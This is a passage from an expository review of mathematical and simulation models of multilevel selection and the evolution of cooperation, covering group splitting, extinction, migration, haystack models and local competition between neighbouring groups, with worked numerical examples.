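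The distribution has peaks at both ends only if θ and k − θ are both below 1, so k must be below 2. If selection between groups is stronger than this, at least one peak disappears. The peak at full cooperation requires θ < 1, which means that groups were already clustered there when the process began. Selection between groups in this model can therefore preserve a cluster of highly cooperative groups but cannot create one.

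### How long the start matters

The result that the starting distribution determines the level of cooperation for ever depends on groups being infinitely large. As time passes, the groups that are still cooperative are those that started ever closer to full cooperation, but a finite group with any defectors must have at least one. In a group of 10,000, that is a share of one in 10,000. If defectors have an advantage of 2% per generation, and chance plays no part, such a group is half defectors after about 460 generations. By then, the level of cooperation depends on whether some groups started with no defectors, and no longer on how the mixed groups were distributed.

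Luo and Mattingly proved that cooperators take over the population if any positive fraction of groups starts with only cooperators. If no group starts within some fixed distance of full cooperation, defectors take over, however large λ is, though this may take a very long time. In one of their examples, nearly all groups start with only defectors and a tiny fraction start close to full cooperation. If that fraction starts close enough, it can grow to almost the whole population and stay there for any given length of time before cooperation collapses. Observing a highly cooperative population for a long time would therefore not show that its cooperation is stable.

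Some starting distributions have no single θ, because the fraction of nearly all-cooperator groups falls irregularly as one approaches full cooperation. Cooney and Mori show that if λ is large enough for cooperation to survive, a population that starts this way never settles. Even its payoff, averaged over all past time, keeps moving between two levels.

Migration eliminates the steady state. In the island model, selection within the most cooperative group lowers its share of cooperators, and so do migrants, who are on average less cooperative than its members. Copying produces more groups like it but none that are more cooperative. The highest share of cooperators in any group therefore keeps falling and eventually reaches zero, however small the migration rate and however large λ. This agrees with the condition a > 2Nms for Kimura's model, where a is the survival advantage of cooperative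 groups and s the advantage of defectors. For fixed m and s, no finite a can satisfy this condition if N is infinite.

Mutation has much the same effect. If one offspring in 10,000 changes type in either direction and defectors have a 2% advantage, every group settles at about 0.5% cooperators. The groups then no longer differ, so λ does not affect the result.

In finite groups, drift keeps producing new differences between groups, and the amount of migration plays the role of θ. For large groups with little migration and weak selection, *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) derives a limiting distribution with density θ(1 − x)^(θ − 1), where θ is now twice a rescaled migration rate. Kimura's model gives a matching result. In it, k corresponds to a/s, and replacing θ with 2Nm turns k > θ into a > 2Nms, which is exactly the condition for cooperators to take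 over. The value of θ, an accident of history in infinitely large groups, therefore depends in finite groups on the number of migrants a group receives per generation, which could be measured.

A finite number of groups adds a further limit, since chance eventually makes the whole population uniform. Luo and Mattingly expect a large population to stay near the Beta distribution for a long time first, though they only sketch the argument. Cooney and colleagues instead compare the chance that one cooperator's descendants take over a population of defectors with the chance of the reverse, assuming that selection within groups is much faster than selection between them. In the donation game, cooperators have the better chance if the ratio of the two strengths of selection, between groups to within groups, exceeds

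(N − 1)/(number of groups − 2) × c/(b − c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and 12 groups, the required ratio is 0.45 for groups of 10 and 4.95 for groups of 100. The conflict between c and b − c therefore carries over to finite populations, but the θ of the infinite model does not appear in this formula.

### The shadow of lower-level selection

Unlike groups in the donation game, some groups do best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Cooney cites experiments in which populations of sugar-digesting yeast grew best with some cheaters present. Even very strong selection between groups cannot produce the best mixture, because under the formula for the long-run payoff, the average payoff never exceeds G(1), the payoff of a group of all cooperators, however large λ becomes. Cooney and colleagues call this the *shadow of lower-level selection*.

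In one game of the kind that Cooney and Mori study, two cooperators get 2.5 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 4.5, so their total is higher than that of two cooperators. The average payoff is G(x) = 2 + 1.5x − x². It is highest, at 2.56, in groups with 75% cooperators, but as λ grows without limit, the groups concentrate at 50% cooperators, where the average payoff is 2.5, the same as at full cooperation.

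When λ is very large, groups are most common at 50% cooperators, well below the best mixture of 75%, because they cannot stay at 75%. The groups that last longest start near full cooperation and gradually lose cooperators. The average payoff in the population is close to 2.5, and a group losing cooperators earns more than that from 100% down to 50%, so its copies keep becoming more common. Below 50% it earns less than the average, and other groups replace it.

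The further the best mixture is from full cooperation, the greater the loss. For games with G(x) = gx − x² plus a constant, where g lies between 1 and 2, the best share of cooperators is g/2, but the groups end up at g − 1. If the best share is 60%, they end up at 20%. As the best share approaches 50%, cooperation falls to zero. Without selection within groups, selection between them would take the population to the best mixture, so even a very weak advantage for defectors makes a large difference.

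A related effect arises when cooperators can differ in how much effort they make. In a game analysed by Cooney and colleagues, a player's payoff is the partner's effort multiplied by (a − own effort), where a is a constant. If a = 10, the best common effort is 5, which gives everyone 25. But greater effort by cooperators also increases the temptation to make none. By their formula, if defectors make no effort and θ/λ = 0.25, a population whose cooperators make an effort of 5 has a long-run average payoff of 18.75. If cooperators make an effort of only 4, the average rises to 20 because more cooperation survives.

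### When groups compete in pairs

In the models so far, how fast a group multiplies depends only on its own payoff, but in a war or a contest for territory it also depends on the opponent. Alexiou and Cooney (2025), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, let groups meet at random in pairs, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The probability that a group with a share x of cooperators defeats one with a share y is ρ(x, y).

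For some rules, this changes nothing. If the probability is ½ + ½(x − y), the model reduces to the multilevel replicator equation with x in place of the group's payoff. For rules that do not simplify in this way, Alexiou and Cooney conjecture that the threshold is

λ\* = θ(πD(1) − πC(1)) / (ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1))

where the denominator is the probability that a group of cooperators defeats a group of defectors, minus the probability that it loses. They derive this from conditions that any steady state would have to meet, without proving that one exists. Their simulations, which all start with groups spread evenly over the scale, agree closely with it.

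Defectors provably take over when λ is small enough. Because the probability of winning a contest cannot exceed 1, the proof guarantees this whenever λ is below θ(πD(1) − πC(1)), no matter how much cooperative groups earn. In the original model, a larger benefit b always lowers the value of λ below which defectors take over, but with contests, a larger b stops helping cooperation once cooperative groups win every contest against defectors. After that, only more frequent contests can help.

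Their simulations also show the shadow of lower-level selection. In a game where groups do best with 75% cooperators, the groups again gather near 50% as λ increases. A group with about 50% cooperators has an even chance of defeating an all-cooperator group.

Contests are much more effective in the *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting once enough others cooperate. Selection within groups moves a group above this tipping point to full cooperation and a group below it to full defection. In a simulation without contests, this polarised the population, with half the groups ending up at each extreme. Alexiou and Cooney prove that any amount of competition between groups leads the whole population to full cooperation, provided that some groups start above the tipping point.

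### When individuals divide instead of groups

If individuals can contribute any amount instead of all or nothing, a population can divide even without groups. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) studies pairs of players who both benefit from their total contribution, while each bears the burden of only their own part. In the paper's example, snow blocks the front porch of an apartment building. A resident would rather shovel alone than be stuck inside, but would prefer a neighbour to do the work.

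In a population where contributions change in small steps, everyone may first move towards the same intermediate contribution. If the cost of each further unit falls faster than its benefit, but less than twice as fast, individuals who contribute slightly more and those who contribute slightly less both do better than the rest. The population then splits into full contributors and non-contributors, which biologists call *evolutionary branching*. If the cost of each further unit falls more slowly than its benefit, or rises, a population of full contributors and non-contributors can instead merge at an intermediate level. Sasaki and Okada find that merging is more likely than branching in this game.

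Branching produces two extremes among individuals, high and low contributors. This is different from polarisation between groups. If a population that has branched is divided at random into large groups, each group contains nearly the same mixture of high and low contributors, so group averages hardly differ and F is close to zero.

The two processes can also operate in the same population. Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli studied this combination in *Evolutionary branching in multi-level selection models* (2024). *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) examines continuous contributions in a Prisoner's Dilemma among groups spread across space.

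## Models of group turnover: how groups split, die and are replaced

Real groups split into halves that may differ, dissolve, or die and leave a site empty for others to settle. The equations of the last two sections instead assume that a successful group replaces another with an exact copy of itself, and in them more frequent replacement raises cooperation. When groups turn over in the more realistic ways, faster turnover can either raise or lower the mean level of cooperation, depending largely on where the members of the new groups come from.

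### Groups that dissolve and re-form

In 1964 the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed the haystack model, in which groups last for one season. As Fog describes in *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, a few mice settle in each haystack early in the season, and their descendants stay there until the haystacks disappear. All the mice then mix, and next season new founders settle new haystacks. Cooperators eat less than defectors, who eat more than they need, so a haystack of cooperators sends out more mice at the end of the season.

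Maynard Smith assumed that defectors take over every mixed haystack before the season ends. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, point out that cooperation can then survive only in haystacks whose founders all cooperate, which are rare unless there are very few founders. If half the mice cooperate and N founders settle each haystack at random, only one haystack in 2^N starts with cooperators alone. For cooperation to spread, such a haystack must send out more than 2^N − 1 times as many mice as any other, which means more than 3 times as many with two founders, 15 with four and 1,023 with ten.

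If groups are founded at random and dissolve after a single generation, F is 1/N. The rule bF > c then becomes b/N > c, which holds only if a cooperator's share of its own contribution exceeds the cost. Cooper and Wallace prove that strong altruism always declines in this case. It can increase only if groups last for several generations but dissolve before defectors take over.

Suppose, for example, that b = 3 and c = 1, that individuals meet in pairs within their group, and that everyone gets one further unit of payoff from other sources. An individual's payoff is its number of offspring, so a group of defectors stays the same size. If half the founders are cooperators, sixteen groups of four would typically include one group with four cooperators, four with three, six with two, four with one and one with none. The share of cooperators falls from 50% to 37.5% after one generation and 36%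 after two, then rises to 41% after three and 52% after four. It recovers because the group that started with only cooperators triples in size every generation. By the fourth, that group has grown from 4 members to 324 and makes up 46% of the population.

Cooper and Wallace let 1% of individuals change type in each generation, so that no such group stays fully cooperative for ever. In their simulations the share of cooperators first falls, then in favourable cases climbs back above its starting value of 50%, and finally declines towards a very low level. Cooperation can survive only if the groups dissolve while the share is above its starting value:

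| b/c | Founders per group | Group lifetimes that let cooperation recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 to 15 generations |
| 6 | 8 | 7 to 10 generations |
| 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 generations |

Larger groups narrow this window and a higher b/c widens it. Lifetimes of about eight generations were the most favourable overall.

Cooper and Wallace also let groups dissolve and re-form repeatedly. With b/c = 3, four founders and a lifetime of eight generations, the population settled into a regular cycle in which the share of cooperators fell after each re-formation and then recovered, moving between about 65% and 81%. With b/c = 6, eight founders, a lifetime of nine generations and no mutation, the result depended mainly on whether at least one group happened to begin with only cooperators. This occurred in about a third of runs, and cooperation then tended to take over. In the other runs, it tended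 to die out.

These windows depend heavily on unlimited growth. With b/c = 10, a group of cooperators multiplies tenfold in every generation, whereas a group of defectors does not grow. Few organisms could sustain tenfold growth for 15 generations. When food or space runs out, cooperative groups stop outgrowing the others, and a long group lifetime brings less benefit.

### Coexistence within groups

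Powers, Penn and Watson (2012), in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*, simulated groups that do have limited resources. Each cycle ran as follows:

1. Individuals from a common pool form groups of a given size at random.
2. They reproduce within their groups for 30 time steps.
3. All groups dissolve, and their members return to the pool. Groups that have grown larger contribute more of them.

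Cooperators compete less strongly than defectors with everyone around them. A group of cooperators therefore grows larger than a group of defectors, but defectors do better than cooperators in a mixed group. This is weak altruism, because a cooperator's restraint also raises its own fitness.

In one version, defectors would eventually eliminate cooperators from any mixed group. After 5,000 cycles, cooperators had taken over the population if the groups were small, but had died out if groups started with more than 10 members.

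In the other version, defectors compete slightly more strongly with one another than with cooperators. As defectors become common, they mostly limit each other's growth, so a mixed group settles at 16.7% cooperators instead of losing them all. Dividing the population into groups raised the share of cooperators above 16.7% at every starting group size that Powers and colleagues tested, up to 100.

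The difference comes from p, the share of cooperators in the common pool. When groups of N founders form at random, the variance in the share of cooperators between groups is p(1 − p)/N. If defectors can eliminate cooperators, p falls towards zero in large groups, and so does the variance. If the two coexist, p cannot fall below the level at which mixed groups settle. At 16.7% cooperators, the shares in groups of 50 founders still have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so there is always variation between groups for selection to act on.

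This widens the range of group sizes over which group selection has some effect, but the effect can be small. In a second set of simulations, mixed groups settled at only 2% cooperators. The share of cooperators in groups of 50 then has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and large groups raised cooperation by less than before. Coexistence also removes part of the problem that group selection is supposed to solve, since cooperators would survive without groups.

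### Groups that split: the Traulsen–Nowak model

Animal and human groups often persist for many generations and divide when they become large. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled this in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). Their population has G groups of at most N individuals, who play the Prisoner's Dilemma within their group. One step of the model goes like this:

1. One individual in the whole population reproduces. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to be the one.
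2. The offspring joins its parent's group.
3. If the group now has more than N members, one of them usually dies at random. With a small probability q, the group splits instead, and its members divide at random into two daughter groups.
4. Whenever a group splits, another group dies, so that the number of groups stays the same. Every group is equally likely to die.

These rules favour cooperative groups only indirectly. Members of these groups have higher payoffs and reproduce more often, so their groups reach maximum size sooner and split more often.

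Traulsen and Nowak compared the chance that a single cooperator's descendants take over a population of defectors with the chance of the reverse. If cooperators have the better chance, and mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population consists only of cooperators more than half the time, so the mean level of cooperation over a long period is above 50%.

The condition is easy to derive if selection is weak and splits are rare. Every group then has time to become uniform before the next split, so a takeover has two stages.

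In the first, the cooperator's descendants must take over their own group. A cooperator earns less than a defector in the same group by c + b/(N − 1). The b/(N − 1) term arises because individuals do not play against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperative partner than a defector does. This disadvantage applies at each of the N − 1 steps from one cooperator to N, for a total of (N − 1)c + b.

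In the second stage, the cooperative group must take over the population by splitting. Its members earn b − c more than members of defector groups, and this advantage counts once at each of the G − 1 steps from one cooperative group to G. Cooperators have the better chance if the advantage outweighs the disadvantage:

(G − 1)(b − c) > (N − 1)c + b

which rearranges to b/c > 1 + N/(G − 2). With many groups this is close to

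**b/c > 1 + N/G**

| Group size N | Number of groups G | Required b/c, from 1 + N/G | From 1 + N/(G − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 13.5 |

The last two populations both contain 1,000 individuals. The one divided into a hundred small groups needs a benefit only slightly above the cost, while the one divided into ten large groups needs a benefit more than ten times the cost. Defectors have more steps at which to use their advantage when groups are larger, and cooperative groups have more steps to use theirs when there are more groups.

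The condition does not depend on q, the probability of splitting. If groups split twice as often, a takeover is faster but just as likely to succeed, as long as splits remain rare enough for groups to become uniform in between. During the second stage, F is 1 and the population is as polarised as it can be until one type has won.

### Migration makes the rate of turnover matter

Suppose a small share m of offspring move to a random group instead of staying with their parent. The condition for large groups and many of them becomes

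b/c > 1 + N/G + m/q

The ratio m/q is the average number of migrants that leave a group per split. With N = G = 10, one migrant per split raises the required b/c from 2 to 3.

Migration reduces cooperation because a single defector who enters a cooperative group is more likely to take it over than a single cooperator who enters a group of defectors. Migration therefore lets defectors spread without their group having to split. Faster turnover raises cooperation here because it leaves less time for migrants to arrive between splits, so if groups split twice as often, only half as many migrants arrive between one split and the next.

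### When uncooperative groups die more often

Groups in the Traulsen–Nowak model die regardless of how cooperative they are. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016) changes only this rule. When one group splits, another dies with a probability inversely proportional to its average fitness, so groups of defectors are more likely to disappear. Böttcher and Nagler suggest wars and famines as cases where this might happen.

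The advantage b − c now counts twice in every replacement, once in deciding which group splits and once in deciding which group dies. Doubling the left-hand side of the earlier inequality gives their result for isolated groups:

b/c > 1 + N/(2G − 3)

With ten groups of 10, the required benefit-to-cost ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.59. With a hundred groups of 10 it falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and with ten groups of 100 it falls from 13.5 to 6.9. The benefit has to exceed the cost by only about half as much as before, so cooperation can succeed in groups about twice as large. The simulations agree closely with the formula.

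Selective death makes the largest absolute difference when groups are few and large. Böttcher and Nagler explain this by considering a lone cooperative group among groups of defectors. If there are many groups, the cooperative one would probably escape death even if groups died at random. With only a few, random death is a serious danger, so the protection it gets from its higher fitness is more useful.

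Selective death also makes cooperation less sensitive to migration. With many large groups, the condition for cooperation is approximately b/c > 1 + (N/G + m/q)/2, so each migrant per split raises the required ratio by half as much as when groups die at random. Under the full formulas for ten groups of 10, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation once there are 80 migrants per split if groups die at random, or 170 if death is selective.

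The results assume that every group is all cooperators or all defectors when one of them splits, so only the difference between these two kinds of group matters. If splits are frequent, many groups are still mixed, and Böttcher and Nagler expect the outcome to depend on how group fitness varies with the number of cooperators.

### Who fills the gap

Random group death has the opposite effect in *The role of selective extinction in promoting cooperation* (Kroumi, 2025). Individuals again play the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups, but the groups do not split. They send migrants into a common pool, and more productive groups send more. Each group dies with a fixed baseline probability plus α times its share of defectors. Migrants from the pool then resettle the empty site.

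Kroumi finds that equal death rates across groups (α = 0) hinder cooperation. Group death can promote cooperation if groups with many defectors die more often and α exceeds a threshold. How much the death rate matters depends on whether individuals gain more by defecting against cooperators or against defectors. In the version of the game with a fixed benefit and cost, both gains equal the cost, c.

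The models disagree about random death because different groups fill the gaps. Suppose a share e of equally large groups dies in each generation. Their replacement changes the mean level of cooperation by

e × (share of cooperators in the new groups − share of cooperators in the dead groups)

If groups die at random, those that die are on average as cooperative as the rest, so turnover raises cooperation only if the new groups are more cooperative than average. In the Traulsen–Nowak model they are, because they come from groups that split, which are more cooperative than average. If 5% of groups die each generation, with an average of 50% cooperators, and new groups with 55% replace them, the mean rises by a quarter of a percentage point per generation. In Kroumi's model, the new groups are mixtures drawn from the whole population, so their share of cooperators exceeds the average only to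 the extent that cooperative groups contribute more migrants to the mixture.

Resettling from a pool also destroys differences between groups. When a highly cooperative group dies, a mixed one takes its place, and the same happens to a group of defectors. In the island model, drift and migration balanced at F = 1/(1 + 2Nm). If a share e of groups dies at random in each generation and N founders from the pool resettle each site, another fraction e of the variance between groups disappears, and the balance becomes

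F = 1/(1 + 2Nm + Ne)

With N = 50 and m = 0.01, F is 0.5 without group death, 0.33 if 2% of groups die per generation and 0.14 if 10% do. Cooperation with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1 spreads only if F is above 0.2, so raising the group death rate from 2% to 10% would make it decline instead of spread.

The same reasoning explains why α must reach a threshold. If cooperators have a disadvantage s within groups, and all groups send equally many migrants, the gain from selective death exceeds the loss within groups when αF > s(1 − F). Substituting the new value of F gives

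α > Ns(2m + e)

Setting e = 0 on the right gives the condition a > 2Nms from Kimura's model, where copies of surviving groups replace dead ones and group death leaves F unchanged. Here, selective deaths also mix the population, because e includes them. In the earlier example of groups of 50 with m = 0.01, s = 0.02 and a mean of 50% cooperators, Kimura's model required the death rates of all-defector and all-cooperator groups to differ by 2 percentage points. If migrants from a pool resettle the sites, the difference must be 4 points when fully cooperative groups never die, and 14 points when they die at a rate of 5%.

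In one version of the ring of groups in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, a daughter of the most successful neighbouring group takes over each empty site, and cooperation was highest when groups died entirely at random. Fog's *selective dispersal* model also combines random death with selective replacement. All groups have the same constant probability of dying, but founders are more likely to come from a neighbouring group if it contains many cooperators.

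Group selection also depends on what happens to the members of a failed group. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists conditions that favour group selection, including small groups, close relatives, little migration and the complete extinction of groups, with no survivors mating in new ones. If defectors leave a collapsing group and join others, its collapse removes few of them from the population and brings defectors into groups that had none.

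In *Simulation of group selection models* (2026), Fog compared many group selection mechanisms, including haystacks, selective extinction and selective dispersal, over wide ranges of group sizes, migration rates and other parameters. Cooperation overcame selection within groups only under very restrictive conditions. Fog concludes that eusocial insects, some parasites and a few other species meet these conditions, but that humans and most other group-living animals probably never did. This conclusion applies to genetic evolution, and Fog thinks that human altruism also required cultural mechanisms such as norms and punishment.

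Fog also criticises game-theoretic models like Traulsen and Nowak's for choosing unrealistic assumptions to suit the mathematics. The criticism has some merit, because their condition b/c > 1 + N/G assumes that groups receive no migrants and become uniform between splits. Migration makes the condition harder to meet. In a population with N = G, ten migrants per split raise the required b/c from 2 to 12, and ten does not seem many for groups that divide once in several generations.

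### Splitting as a source of differences

A split can make groups differ in their level of cooperation, but it does not by itself change the mean, because the two daughter groups together contain the same individuals as their parent. If a group of 100 with 50 cooperators splits and each member joins one of the daughters at random, one daughter might have 55% cooperators and the other 45%, which is a typical deviation from the parent's share.

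Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli examined this effect in *Fission as a source of variation for group selection* (2024), using a number r to describe how unevenly groups divide. At r = 1, the result is much the same as if every member tossed a coin to choose a daughter group. For small r, the variance between the two daughters is proportional to r².

One split at r = 1 produces about as much variance as one generation of drift, so splitting large groups by coin toss adds little to the differences between groups. In groups of 100, such a split adds about 0.01 to F, and cooperation with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1 would need about 20 times as much.

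A higher r means that similar individuals tend to leave together. If members leave in blocks of k individuals of the same type, there are only N/k independent choices, so the variance is k times as large and r is √k. An r of 2 corresponds to blocks of four. An r of 5, the highest value in the simulations of *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, corresponds to a group of 100 dividing as four blocks of 25. This is an extreme case, though a group made up of a few large families that each stayed together might come close to it.

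In those simulations, individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and groups are large enough for the model to leave out drift. Without splitting and replacement, average cooperation falls to nearly zero in every group. Splitting and replacement can sustain cooperation, and its level is then higher at r = 2 than at r = 1 for the same strength of selection within groups. More frequent splits should help in such a model, because they renew the differences between groups more often and leave less time for defection to spread between splits.

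However, groups can split more often without selection between them becoming stronger. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* models a group's splitting rate as a constant plus a term proportional to the group's size. Raising the constant makes all groups split more often without favouring any of them, while raising the size-dependent term gives an advantage to groups that grow large.

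### Deaths of individuals

A high death rate among individuals has a different effect from a high death rate among groups. If members of large groups die and reproduce twice as fast while groups split and die at the same rate as before, selection within groups runs twice as fast but selection between groups continues at the same rate. This halves λ in the multilevel replicator equation, and cooperation declines.

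Individual deaths that leave empty space can nevertheless help cooperators. Júnior, Amaral and Wardil (2019), in *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated individuals on a square grid of 10,000 sites, with no groups. Each individual plays a weak form of the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, where T is greater than 1, and all other payoffs are zero. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, but only if a neighbouring site is empty. All individuals have the same death rate.

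As the death rate rises, the number of defectors falls steadily, while the number of cooperators first rises and then falls. With T = 4, cooperators die out at low death rates and survive at intermediate rates, but the whole population dies out when the rate is too high.

When the death rate is low, the grid is crowded and defectors nearly always have cooperators within reach. A higher death rate breaks the population into separate patches. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators form their own patches, where they mostly meet one another. Defectors with no cooperators nearby get no payoff and reproduce only at the basic rate of 1, so a population of defectors cannot survive a death rate above 1. Cooperators increase one another's reproduction and survive until the death rate reaches about 1.2.

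The number of sites that cooperators occupy peaks at moderate death rates. Once defectors have disappeared, further deaths reduce the number of cooperators, but the mean level of cooperation, as a share of the living population, stays at 100% until the population dies out.

The patches work somewhat like groups, but they are not units that split and die as a whole. Deaths strike individuals at random and help cooperators by separating them from defectors, whereas the death of a group removes all its members together. Raising either death rate can increase cooperation, but for different reasons:

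| What dies, and what replaces it | Differences between groups | Mean level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| All groups dissolve and re-form at random | Return to the level set by chance among founders | Highest when groups last several generations; strong altruism declines if they last only one |
| Random groups; daughters of groups that split replace them | Persist, and uneven splits add more | Rises if b/c is high enough; faster turnover helps by outpacing migration |
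| Random groups; migrants from a common pool replace them | Shrink | Falls |
| Mostly uncooperative groups; daughters of groups that split replace them | Persist | Rises more easily than with random death |
| Mostly uncooperative groups; migrants from a common pool replace them | Shrink | Rises only if death is selective enough |
| Random individuals on a grid; offspring of neighbours replace them | No fixed groups, but cooperators gather in patches | Rises from low to moderate death rates; at very high rates everyone dies |

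## Simulations of groups that compete with their neighbours

In most of the models so far, a successful group can replace any other group. Real groups mostly fight or displace their neighbours. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) gives the example of the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the west bank of the Nile and usually feud with the settlements next to them. Such local competition can make it harder for cooperation to spread, because cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours.

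### The cancellation effect

Biologists first noticed the problem among individuals. If offspring settle near their parents, cooperators live among other cooperators and receive more help than defectors do. But they also compete for space with neighbours who benefit from the same help. If individuals compete over the same distance as they cooperate, the two effects cancel, and costly cooperation cannot evolve however large its benefit. Akdeniz and van Veelen credit this discovery to Peter Taylor and, separately, to David Sloan Wilson and two colleagues, who published it in 1992.

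Something similar happens to groups. Suppose twenty groups stand in a ring, with ten all-cooperator groups side by side, followed by ten all-defector groups. When a cooperative group copies itself over a randomly chosen neighbour, it usually replaces another cooperative group, and nothing changes. Only the two cooperative groups at the ends of the block have a defector group as a neighbour, and each replaces it in half of its copies, so on average one copy in ten makes cooperation more common. If copies could land anywhere in the ring, about half of them would replace a defector group.

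Groups of defectors have the same difficulty, so local competition slows both kinds of group equally. This doesn't harm cooperation if every group is uniform. But if migration keeps groups mixed, defectors still spread within them as fast as before, while selection between groups is about a fifth as strong. In the multilevel replicator equation, this would correspond to a lower λ.

To measure the effect, Akdeniz and van Veelen placed groups in a ring and let three kinds of event occur at random:

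- An individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the same group. Defectors are more likely to reproduce.
- A group makes an exact copy of itself. Groups with more cooperators are more likely to do so.
- Two individuals from neighbouring groups change places.

The simulations used two rules for where a group's copy goes. Under the local rule, the copy replaces one of the parent group's two neighbours. Under the global rule, a random group in the ring dies, and the groups in between shift one place to make room. The copy starts next to its parent under both rules, so they differ only in which groups compete.

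Let R be the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups, on the same scale as F. Suppose selection is weak, there are many groups, and individuals are as likely to die in the replacement of their whole group as on their own. Cooperation then has the advantage if

- b/c > (1 − F)/F under global competition
- b/c > (1 − F)/(F − R) under local competition

Here b is a cooperative group's advantage after subtracting its members' costs, so it can be smaller than c. The global condition is the familiar rule bF > c, rewritten for this net benefit. Under local competition, the condition depends on how much more the members of a group resemble each other than they resemble members of neighbouring groups.

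For 50 groups of 10, the exact versions of these conditions give:

| Migrants per group per generation | Required b/c, global competition | Required b/c, local competition |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 6.4 |

With almost no migration, groups are nearly always uniform and the range of competition makes no difference. With about one migrant per generation, cooperation needs four times as much benefit when competition is local as when it is global. The gap closes only when individuals move so often that the whole population mixes between one reproduction and the next. Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that cooperation needs a larger benefit under local competition whenever there are more than three groups, and their simulations with stronger selection show a similar gap.

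The result also affects how to interpret measurements of F in real populations. With 1.2 migrants per generation, F is 0.68 under global competition and 0.81 under local competition. Someone who measured 0.81 and assumed global competition would conclude that a b/c of 0.24 is enough. The true requirement is about eight times as high, because neighbouring groups are also closely related, with an R of 0.71. Most field studies report only F, so where competition is local, they overstate how favourable conditions are to cooperation.

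### Groups that play the dilemma with each other

In the model just described, selection between groups favours cooperation, and local competition weakens it. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, by Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, instead gives defection the advantage at both levels. Individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma within groups, and the groups play another one with their neighbours.

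The simulations have 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals, arranged in a ring. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. When an individual with level x meets one with level y, the first receives a payoff of By − Cx, with B = 2.5 and C = 1. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring than others in their group, but every group has the same average birth rate, so cooperative groups do not grow larger.

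A group's level of cooperation is the average over its members. The group receives B times the average level of its two neighbours, minus C times its own level. A cooperative group therefore helps the groups next to it at its own expense. If any group could meet any other, the less cooperative groups would always do better.

In a ring, however, cooperative groups can sit side by side. Suppose a block of groups at level 0.8 borders a block at level 0.2:

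| Group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, inside its block | 1.2 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.45 |
| Uncooperative, at the border | 1.05 |
| Uncooperative, inside its block | 0.3 |

At the border the uncooperative group has much the higher payoff. Whether it gains ground depends on how groups replace one another, and Ispolatov and colleagues tried two rules:

- *Birth-Death*. A group splits, with high-payoff groups more likely to be the one. One daughter keeps the site, and the other replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff.
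- *Death-Birth*. A group dies, with low-payoff groups more likely to be the one. The neighbour with the higher payoff splits, and one of its daughters takes the empty site.

Each rule combines a global choice, among all 1,000 groups, with a local choice between two neighbours. The parameter σ sets how strongly payoffs affect the global choice, and at σ = 0 that choice is random.

The payoffs in the table explain why the local choice matters so much. Under Birth-Death, if the cooperative group at the border splits, its neighbours have payoffs of 1.2 and 1.05. Its daughter replaces the uncooperative neighbour, which has 1.05, and the cooperative block grows. If the uncooperative group at the border splits, its neighbours have payoffs of 0.45 and 0.3, and its daughter replaces the one with 0.3, which is also uncooperative. Splits elsewhere also replace a group with one of the same type. Under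 Death-Birth, if either border group dies, a daughter of a cooperative group fills the site. The border can therefore move only towards the uncooperative groups, provided that B is more than twice C.

If the local choice is random instead, the uncooperative border group, with its payoff of 1.05, splits more often and dies less often than the cooperative one, so the cooperative block shrinks. In simulations with a random local choice, cooperation could not survive under either rule. Under Birth-Death, it could not survive even without selection within groups, and stronger global selection sped up the decline. More uneven splits did not prevent the decline.

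Selection in the global choice, by contrast, is optional. Without selection within groups, cooperation under Birth-Death was highest when the group to split was chosen at random. This fits the example, in which the cooperative block grows only when a group with a payoff of 0.45 splits. That group splits less often the more strongly the global choice favours high payoffs. Under Death-Birth, a random global choice produced the most cooperation in every case, and cooperation was somewhat lower than under Birth-Death.

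Under Birth-Death, there was an exception when selection within groups was fairly strong compared with the differences that splits created. Cooperation was highest at a σ of about 1 to 2. This is probably because the groups with the highest payoffs are then often inside cooperative blocks, where their daughters replace neighbours that have lost cooperators. Choosing only the very best groups lowered cooperation again.

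Selection within groups ranged from weak to considerable across these simulations. In the time it takes for one split per group, the average level in a group whose members are spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls by about 0.008 at the weakest setting and about 0.08 at the strongest.

Ispolatov and colleagues also placed groups on a 50 × 50 square grid, each with four neighbours, and raised B to 4.5. The mean level of cooperation settled at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong. Both runs used extremely uneven splits (r = 5), which favour cooperation.

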